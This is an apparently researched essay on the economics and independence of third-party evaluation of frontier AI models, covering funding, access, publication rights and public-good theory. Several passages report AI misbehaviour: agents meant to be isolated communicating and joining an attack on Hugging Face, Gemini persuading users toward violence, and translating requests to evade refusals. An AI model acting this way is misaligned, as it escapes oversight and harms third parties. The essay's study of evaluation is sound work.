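Under issuer-pays, a company chooses and pays the firm that assesses it. The company can approach several assessors and hire the one that seems most accommodating. The assessor knows that the company will choose again next year. In a borderline case, giving the company the benefit of the doubt has no immediate downside, while a strict finding may lose the assessor its next contract. The assessor therefore has a reason to be lenient without being bribed. Even if no assessor changes its standards, strict assessors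 lose clients to lenient ones, and the average report becomes more generous.

Let F be the future fees an assessor expects from a client, r the amount by which a critical report raises the chance of losing them, e the chance that somebody exposes a lenient report, and R what exposure would cost the assessor in other business. Leniency pays if

r × F > e × R

Suppose F is $4m, r is 0.5, R is $10m and e, the chance of exposure, is 0.1. A critical report then costs the assessor an expected $2m and a lenient one $1m, so the assessor has a reason to be lenient. If the chance of exposure were above 20%, an honest, critical report would have the lower expected cost.

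Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, are the best-known example. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank bundling home loans into securities could ask several agencies how they would rate the bundle and then hire the most generous. A few banks supplied much of this business, so an agency could lose a lot of revenue by disappointing one of them.

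The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. That doesn't prove the fees were to blame, because the agencies had also failed to allow for a nationwide fall in house prices.

A change in who paid for bond ratings provides better evidence. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave to 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's was already charging borrowers, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it also began charging borrowers, when its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Ratings rose only for bonds expected to bring larger fees or issued by weaker borrowers, where leniency was worth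 most.

### A trial with factory auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement, run with the regulator.

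The trial covered 473 plants. A control group of 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the organisers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to do back-checks, repeating a sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they added a bonus for auditors' accuracy.

Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The true figure, according to the back-checks, was 59%. The auditors' readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report wrongly that a plant had complied. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully on those under the new arrangement, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

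Actual pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Their owners presumably expected the regulator to act once it could see who was breaking the law.

In the formula above, back-checks raise e, and random assignment brings r close to zero because a strict auditor can't lose a client who never chose it. The plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial doesn't show how much each change achieved or whether central payment would be enough by itself.

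AI evaluators face the same problem of repeat business. An evaluator that depends on contracts from three or four laboratories has at least as much reason to please them as a factory auditor has to please one of several hundred plants.

This remedy is harder to apply to AI evaluation. Gujarat had a legal limit, a standard way of measuring emissions and a regulator that could punish offenders. AI evaluators usually have no agreed limit to compare their results with, and AISI, for one, has no regulatory power. A bonus for accuracy also requires someone to know the right answer. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading in an afternoon, but a second team of AI evaluators would need the developer to grant access again, and its score could differ simply because it gave the model more tokens.

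Random assignment works when assessors are interchangeable. Most evaluators of frontier models specialise, so random assignment might give a cybersecurity evaluation to experts on pathogens. A pooled fund, the closest counterpart to Gujarat's central pool, would not solve this problem.

### FrontierMath and a funder with the answers

Funding can damage trust even when nobody accuses the evaluator of leniency. Epoch AI published FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

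Epoch explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to about 50 problems that Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the arrangement earlier, that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness.

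Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company with the questions and answers could gain an advantage without training on them, such as by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that did best. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI had probably used a different version, more computing power and a slightly different set of problems, so the gap from OpenAI's own result isn't evidence of cheating.

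The held-back solutions allow a partial check. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions the company has seen than on the others, something is wrong. But so few solutions are held back that the check can detect only large differences. A model with a true accuracy of 25% on both sets would often have scores several points apart by chance, and only a gap of about 13 points or more would be good evidence of a problem.

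Epoch could have avoided much of the damage by announcing the funding at the start. Readers would still have wondered about OpenAI's access, but they would have heard about it from Epoch before they saw the score.

### METR takes no payment but needs access

METR goes further, with a policy that it says rules out funding from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier laboratories. It relies instead on donors and a small contract with the European AI Office. It does accept model access and what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies it assesses.

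The free usage can be worth a lot. In the summer of 2026, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked inside OpenAI to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 of free credits in six days on site. By the break-even rule, an evaluator with $10m of its own that accepted $400,000 in credits would gain from them only if it kept more than about 96% of its credibility.

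An evaluator could in principle buy its own credits, but it couldn't have bought OpenAI's internal transcripts. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three were about models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which release open-weight models. METR has depended on developers' cooperation to assess closed models.

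Here access replaces the fee in the earlier formula. F becomes the value of being invited back, and r the amount by which a harsh report raises the chance of losing the invitation. An unpaid evaluator can have as much to lose as a paid one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the company controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays one.

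METR has been unusually open about how working with AI companies affects what it publishes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the published report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that gave them approval over some reports. But they could redact private information, and METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

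Participants in METR's pilot could also withdraw silently until they had approved the use of their private information, so nobody outside the pilot could have known whether a fifth company had dropped out. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, four have a serious weakness, and two of those four withdraw. Two of the eight companies left in the report, or 25%, have the weakness, when the true figure is 40%. Readers would think the industry safer than it is, even if every sentence in the report were accurate.

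Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that short or restricted access can also make an evaluator's work less rigorous. At OpenAI, the investigators originally had two days on site. After they flagged gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, but they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that they still couldn't question the model involved.

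OpenAI could redact any private information from that report, apart from the scope and terms of the engagement. METR acknowledged that it was aware the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, which were serious. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Even if the relationship softened the report, it didn't hide the main facts. But outsiders can't compare the published version with the one METR would have written if it had never needed OpenAI again.

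### Who decides what outsiders may publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed within days. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of the two said that by 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in talks with some evaluators.

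Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports but said it normally redacted confidential information.

AI companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some information secret, since an evaluator who works inside one laboratory could take its secrets to another. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, so a redaction may hide a risk even if the company made it in good faith.

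On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of outside evaluators with different publication rights. The table is based on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve it | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
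| Middle | More information | No approval needed. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None |
| Highest | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Similar to the middle tier | METR, with six staff |

The highest tier goes well beyond a two-day visit. METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They can say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified, provided they don't reveal what it covered. This arrangement is close to what Charnock and colleagues had recommended the month before, which was that the evaluator keep editorial control and the developer have only a narrow right to redact. They also recommended a detailed public report at least every three months.

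Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic set out four conditions that evaluators of frontier models should meet: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. The lowest tier does not meet the last condition, because SecureBio needs permission to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.

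Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. This is sensible if the company wants to learn whether it can trust a new evaluator with confidential information. But it also means that SecureBio is writing about Anthropic while Anthropic decides whether to grant it these privileges. This creates the same conflict of interest as a pending contract renewal, even though no fee is involved.

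Anthropic pays Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, directly for its work. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic does this because the work is important and urgent, but would like the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long run. Reuters adds that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty therefore seems, for now, to have less freedom to publish than METR, which Anthropic doesn't pay. This gives readers two reasons for caution about a Faculty report, the fee and the tighter limits on publication.

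Even the highest tier excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Excluding architecture could matter a lot, because researchers monitor many models by reading the reasoning they write before acting, and some architectures make this harder. An evaluator who can't examine the architecture may struggle to judge how long such monitoring will keep working.

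Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but METR has less power than a bank examiner. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR still has some leverage, because a laboratory that expelled a respected evaluator would look as though it had something to hide. That may help explain why METR's publication rights have improved with each arrangement.

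### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At OpenAI, similar conversations became part of a dispute over the dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

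On 1 October, OpenAI told AFP that three employees it had fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal sources who alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI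 had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email, according to TechCrunch coverage summarised in UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. She said she had received the access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it afterwards, but had then accidentally opened a confidential message and told the executive. All three denied any part in a leak to The Information about the architectures of OpenAI's newest models.

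In a 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, but it didn't specify the breach and said it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

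The two sides haven't published enough for outsiders to tell why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and OpenAI may know things it can't fairly disclose. The researchers may equally be right that they were dismissed for their contact with evaluators or their warnings.

The effect on evaluation depends only partly on who is right. In a post on X that CNBC quotes, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If even a few well-placed employees feel this way, an evaluator may never hear about a log file it should have asked for. OpenAI could reduce the fear without admitting fault by writing down in advance what staff may share with evaluators and how to check before sharing it.

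A few days after the dispute became public, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help most with problems that nobody has written down. They would protect the employee only if managers couldn't work out who had talked, and that may be hard to prevent in an office where the evaluators use the company's laptops.

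## Who pays for third-party evaluation of frontier models

Private interviews are inexpensive, but someone has to pay the interviewers. Outside government, philanthropists, AI companies and investors provide the money. Their published figures are hard to compare because some are a charity's income, some are pledges, and some are investments in start-ups that may do little safety testing.

### The evaluations that developers cite

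*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies which organisation carried out each evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, and who funded that organisation. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer had tested its own model. The other 166 or so average about two per card.

Few outside evaluators appear in the cards, and several developers use the same ones. Some of these evaluators take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The researchers also found that a small set of charitable, corporate and government funders kept recurring. Some funders would recur by chance, but the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

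The map covers only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, so the true concentration could be higher or lower. The Audacious Project, one of METR's backers, pools money from many philanthropists, so one name can stand for many donors. A donor who gave to METR both directly and through a pooled fund would look like two funders. Developers also choose which outside evaluations to cite. The paper counts evaluations, not dollars, so a quick automated test counts the same as a month of expert work.

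The large internal share still fits poorly with the pure public good model, in which only the laboratory with the most to gain would pay for testing. Most developers test their own models, as the joint-product model predicts. We can't tell from the count which of those tests they would drop if somebody else paid.

### Donors' money

In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at the conference organisation TED, committed about $38m to Project Canary, a collaboration between RAND and METR. RAND (2024) said the project aimed to build tools that all frontier developers could use before releasing a model, and promised to share the methods to help newer evaluators get started. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) put METR's share at about $17m, which leaves about $21m for RAND.

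METR's yearly income is smaller than its headline grants suggest. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a database entry on the charity, lists revenue of $13.6m and an operating budget of $8.2m, and says no single source provided half or more of the revenue. Impala dates these figures to 2025, but press reports give the $13.6m as contributions for 2024.

METR then raised about $71m in commitments over the six months to August 2026, according to Business Standard. Donors often pay a commitment in instalments, so doubling this figure wouldn't give METR's annual budget. METR estimated in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5m in 2026. At a combined $15m a year, $71m would last nearly five years.

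Adding commitments to income can also count the same money twice. American charities generally record an unconditional pledge as revenue in the year a donor makes it, even if the cash arrives over several years. This can make a charity's revenue look erratic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post based on tax filings, reports that Redwood Research had revenue of $10m in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood had reserves, so it kept working and spent $2.9m in 2024. Its assets fell in two years from $12m to $6.5m, which would last a little over two more years at the 2024 rate of spending, and it depended on finding another large donor.

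METR's published list of supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and AISI. METR bans gifts from laboratory employees, a policy repeated in its *Why donate?*, but it used to allow them within limits.

Other evaluators rely more visibly on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which *AI safety funder bulletin* describes as by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Epoch AI's *Support us* discloses grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5m in April 2025 and $22.7m in October 2026, alongside paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Only part of this money is for evaluation, since Epoch also studies topics such as the cost of building AI. Epoch also lists METR as a client, for a software engineering benchmark, so the two organisations'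 budgets overlap.

Smaller donors tend to fill particular gaps. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, made three evaluation grants totaling $763,000 in the first half of 2026. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists $500,000 for FAR.AI and $200,000 for Apart Research, both to develop tests that the EU AI Office can use to check whether models manipulate people. The remaining $63,000 went to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard that presents evaluation results in a common format, which CAISI has adopted.

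### AI companies' money

The closest thing to a joint budget among the laboratories is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. It began in October 2023 with a little over $10m from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The announcement gave only the total, so outsiders can't tell which company contributed most or how much came from the philanthropists. Four competitors paying into one fund is more cooperation than the simplest public good model predicts, but the amount is very small for companies of their size.

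Companies plan to spend far more on evaluation of their own models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1bn over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. That averages at least $200m a year each, about 24 times METR's operating budget in the Impala entry. Accenture's Faculty business will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess whether they act as intended.

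These are expectations of future investment, so we can't count them as spending yet. "Capacity" could cover recruitment, training and software as well as tests. We also can't safely add the two sums to get $2bn, because Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. If Accenture uses those payments to hire evaluators, both companies could count the same salaries.

Accenture's money may be partly an investment in a new line of business. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the arrangement isn't exclusive and that Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and inside knowledge of how models fail would presumably be useful in that work, so evaluation looks like a joint product for Accenture as well as for Anthropic.

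Anthropic had the same mixture of motives when it offered in 2024 to pay outsiders to develop evaluations. It wanted to create "valuable tools that benefit the whole ecosystem", but one of its three priorities was assessing AI safety levels, the categories its own policy uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety* reported that it wasn't clear how Anthropic would share what it paid for with the rest of the industry.

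OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. Goodfire's role is therefore partly product development, which a company could want even if it had no interest in informing the public.

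Commentators disagree about why OpenAI did this. ITPro attributed it to political pressure after the summer's incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and thought nobody had forced the company to act. If political pressure was the reason, OpenAI's private benefit was protection from regulators, which might disappear when their attention moves elsewhere.

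### Free access and tokens

OpenAI is supplying Apollo's team of six with tools and computing power for four months, according to Mowshowitz. Such contributions rarely have a published price. Investigators used roughly $400,000 in credits during six days at OpenAI in the summer, equal to about 5% of the operating budget that the Impala entry gives for METR. Several laboratories also gave METR free access for general research, according to a fundraising post by its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes.

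The list price probably overstates the value of free usage. A laboratory with spare computers bears only the cost of electricity and some wear, although one that is short of computers may lose a sale. METR might also have bought much less if it had been paying. If it would have spent only $100,000 of its own money on the same investigation, the free credits saved it $100,000, and the rest of the credits went to work it wouldn't have bought at full price.

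A laboratory also decides how useful the access it gives testers will be. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers said they sometimes had days to study a model where they used to have weeks. They often shared one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. In November 2026, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported that OpenAI's new programme appeared much more restrictive than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

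### Investors' money

Some evaluators are start-ups that expect to make a profit. LMArena ranks models by asking the public to choose between two anonymous answers, and sells evaluation services to AI companies. It raised $100m in May 2025 and another $150m in January 2026, at a valuation of about $1.7bn. Vals AI, also backed by venture capital, tests models on professional work such as law and finance.

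LMArena's $250m from investors is more than three times METR's recent commitments, but the gap doesn't measure how much investors care about safety. They bought shares in a company, which can spend the money on sales staff or a better website. Customers mainly want to know which model gives better answers. A popularity ranking is weak evidence of whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and a test for that has far fewer paying customers.

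### The models against the record

Pure and joint-product models give different answers about laboratories and donors. The table compares them with the public record.

| Question | If evaluation is a pure public good | If it is a joint product | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which laboratories pay? | The one with the most to gain | All that get enough private benefit | Several test their own models, and four paid into the AI Safety Fund |
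| Which tests do they pay for? | Those the main payer values most | More of those that help their products | Partial support from social-impact reporting by Reuel and colleagues. No data on spending by type of test |
| How unequal are their payments? | Extremely | Unequal, but with several payers | No data that would allow a comparison |
| Do laboratories cut back when donors pay? | Yes, dollar for dollar | Partly for shared work, fully for free private testing | No data |
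| Who donates? | Only the donors who care most | Many, if giving is its own reward | METR names more than a dozen supporters, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds funding concentrated |
| Do donors cut back when other donors pay? | Yes | Less, if they enjoy giving | No data beyond individual remarks |

The row on unequal payments is weak evidence for the pure model's prediction that one laboratory pays for nearly everything. Among the laboratories, only Anthropic has announced a sum as large as $1bn for outside evaluation, but the others may be spending money that they haven't announced. We also don't know what any of them spends on internal testing, which is probably where most of the money goes.

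The missing data on cutbacks matter most because they would best distinguish the public-good model from the joint-product model. Donations to METR and companies' promises both grew in 2026, but this may be because the attack on Hugging Face made everybody value evaluation more. Laboratories could provide the missing data by publishing their budgets for each kind of test. This wouldn't reveal any test questions, though it might embarrass a company that had made cuts.

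A commenter on the METR founder's fundraising post admired the organisation but doubted that it was the best choice for individual donors who follow effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation. METR's success with the Audacious Project suggested to the commenter that it could raise money elsewhere. A donor in the pure model, who cares only about the total, should reason the same way. If every donor assumed that METR was easy to fund, it could end up short of money.

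### Tests that companies would have bought anyway

Philanthropists call a grant additional if it pays for something that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Donors who want their grants to be additional therefore have reason to fund tests that no laboratory is already buying.

Independence complicates that advice. Suppose a donor spends a dollar on a test that would be worth V dollars to the public if nobody else ran it. Let x be the chance that a laboratory would have paid for the test itself, and I the extra value to the public of having an independent version. If the laboratory puts any money it saves to no public use, the donor's dollar is worth

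(1 − x) × V + x × I

For example, a hacking test might have a V of 4 and an 80% chance that a laboratory will pay for it, while a manipulation test has a V of 2 and a 10% chance. If independence adds only 50 cents of value, the donor gets $1.20 of value from the hacking test and $1.85 from the manipulation test. If independence adds $2, the figures become $2.40 and $2.00. The hacking test becomes the better choice when I, the value independence adds, exceeds about $1.43.

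So it can make sense for donors to fund a repeat of a test that a company has already run, but only where outsiders have good reason to distrust the company's version. METR's work on whether developers could lose control of their agents seems a strong candidate for this funding. A company could lose a lot by admitting such a problem, and voluntary promises of outside checks are weak. For instance, in the policy that Stelling and colleagues attribute to Anthropic, the company promised to publish key materials and consult experts but didn't require anybody to replicate its results.

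METR refuses company money, so if donors withdrew, it couldn't charge Anthropic for its work without changing its rules. Donations are therefore probably essential to METR as an organisation, but they may be less essential to the testing, because Anthropic's deal with Accenture shows that it will pay an outsider when it has to. When Anthropic announced that deal, it was already in talks with METR about embedded work that METR would fund itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

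The case for funding manipulation tests is easier to make. Founders Pledge reports that Google is the only major laboratory whose published safety framework tracks persuasion or manipulation as a formal capability. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when users made it directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

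If FAR.AI's finding caused that change, outside testing led a laboratory to do more, which is the opposite of crowding out. Founders Pledge was explaining why it funds FAR.AI, so it had a reason to choose a flattering example. Google might also have acted anyway. Still, it is plausible that the finding caused the change, because Google could ignore the danger until an outsider measured it, and the embarrassing result then gave it a reason to act.

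Laws will change which grants fund work that would not happen otherwise. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, as Charnock and colleagues describe. Once a company has to buy such an audit, a donor who pays for it only saves the company money. Donors could instead help develop better audit methods, which every auditor could then use. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests sorting potential developers of a test by both capability and suitability. Capability matters to donors because they could fund a test that nobody is able to build.

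### More money than people

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem with outside evaluation was "as always" money, because evaluators need a viable business model. But METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funds. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard.

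Both can be right, since a small evaluator without METR's reputation may well need money first. Barnes's view seems to have changed as METR grew. In her earlier fundraising post, she called staff the central constraint but added that fundraising somewhat limited recruitment because AI companies offered such high pay. The more recent commitments would pay all 35 employees the top advertised salary for about four years, excluding computing and other costs.

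When skilled people are scarce, some of any new money goes into higher pay for the people already doing the work. Let e be the percentage by which the number of qualified evaluators rises when pay rises by 1%. If the total wage bill grows by a factor g, the number of evaluators grows by a factor of

g^(e/(1 + e))

If e, the wage elasticity of the supply of evaluators, is 0.5 and donors double the wage bill, the number of evaluators rises by 26% and average pay rises by 59%. If e is 2, because more engineers are willing to retrain, the same doubling raises the number of evaluators by 59%. In the short run e is probably low, since it takes time to learn how to catch a model cheating on a test.

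Competition for staff can therefore crowd out testing even if no funder cuts its budget. If METR hires a researcher from another evaluator, METR's capacity grows but the total may not. If Accenture uses its promised $1bn to outbid non-profits, some of their donors' money will go towards matching its offers. Accenture would add more to total capacity by training people who are new to the field. METR has done some of this. Its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions recruits from top PhD programmes, as well as infrastructure contractors who became permanent staff.

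Some other inputs are scarce too. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy details of these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A set of 20 would cost $1m to $2m, not including the cost of writing the tasks, and each flaw would lose much of its value as a test once it became public.

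Sharing infrastructure helps most with the shortage of engineers. In the spring of 2026 METR released the code for Hawk, its platform for running very large-scale evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Suppose five evaluators would each need two engineers to maintain separate platforms, but could maintain a shared one with four engineers in total. Sharing would free six engineers for other work, equal to about a sixth of METR's staff, without anyone having to outbid an AI company to hire them.

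## Why states fund evaluation, and how much

Governments also run AI evaluations, but their spending does not seem to fit the theory of public goods. Under that theory, when a few countries share a public good, the one with the most to gain should pay for most of it, as the United States did in NATO. The United States has the world's largest economy and most of the leading AI developers, but Britain spends roughly eight times as much on its testing institute as the United States does. Britain's economy is about an eighth as big, and its best-known AI laboratory belongs to Google.

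In the earlier examples, the total was the sum of what everyone spent. Some kinds of evaluation don't combine that way, which changes the prediction about who pays.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

An aggregation rule determines how separate contributions combine into the total supplied. Hirshleifer (1983) compared three of them in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under the sum rule, every contribution adds to the total. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, and under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest. If each household along a river builds its own stretch of flood bank, the weakest-link rule applies, because water comes in over the lowest stretch however high the others are.

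Inventing a test method is close to a best-shot public good, meaning that the benefit depends on the best single contribution. AISI's Inspect software is free to use, so a slightly worse version from another country would add very little. Testing models is closer to a sum, in which each institute's work adds to the total, as long as the institutes test different models and share what they find.

Closing gaps between jurisdictions is close to a weakest-link public good. If nine countries require testing and a tenth lets a company offer a dangerous model untested, criminals in all ten can use it over the internet. Languages can leave similar gaps. If a model refuses a request in English, an attacker can translate it into a language that nobody tested and try again.

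None of these tasks fits its rule exactly. Two teams are more likely than one to invent a good method, and a country with poor tests still gets some protection from other countries' work. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats such intermediate cases as "better shot" and "weaker link" goods.

### Who pays in a group of three countries

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out who pays under each rule. Each party chooses its effort x to make

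v × P(F) − c × x

as large as possible. Here v is what success is worth to that party, c is its cost per unit of effort, and P(F) is the probability of success. F is the sum, the largest or the smallest of everyone's efforts, depending on the rule.

To keep this example comparable with the laboratory example, ln Q replaces P(F) and a unit of effort costs $1m. Using invented figures, suppose evaluation is worth 60 ln Q to a large country, 30 ln Q to a medium one and 10 ln Q to a small one.

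| Rule | Who pays if each country decides alone ($m a year) | Resulting Q | Best Q for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The large country pays 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Best shot | The large country pays 60, or the medium one pays 30 | 60 or 30 | 100, all from one country |
| Weakest link | All three pay the same amount, at most 10 | 10 at most | 33.3, from each country |

The sum rule gives the familiar result. Under best shot, Varian concludes that only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will pay, but this example has a second stable outcome. If the medium country is already paying $30m, the large one would have to spend the full $60m to double Q, because only the larger contribution counts. Doubling Q is worth only about $41.6m to the large country, so it pays nothing. Under the sum rule, it could double Q by adding only $30m, so it would pay.

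With these logarithmic benefits, the second outcome is possible if the large country values evaluation less than about 2.7 times as much as the medium one does. The small country could never be the only payer here, because both of the others would find it worthwhile to contribute.

Under the weakest-link rule, the small country won't go above 10, and anything the others contribute beyond that would be wasted. All three could also get stuck at a lower level, with each refusing to move first. Varian shows that they avoid this if they choose one after another, because the first country knows that the others will match it up to the level they want.

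Hirshleifer found that free riding tends to cause a smaller shortfall in a public good under weakest link than under the sum rule, and a larger one under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play such games in turn, and the results strongly supported the theory.

But the weakest-link result in this example depends heavily on the countries being alike. If evaluation were worth 33.3 ln Q to each of the three, each would willingly pay 33.3, which is the best amount. In the unequal group, the least interested country keeps everyone at 30% of the best level, compared with 60% under the sum rule.

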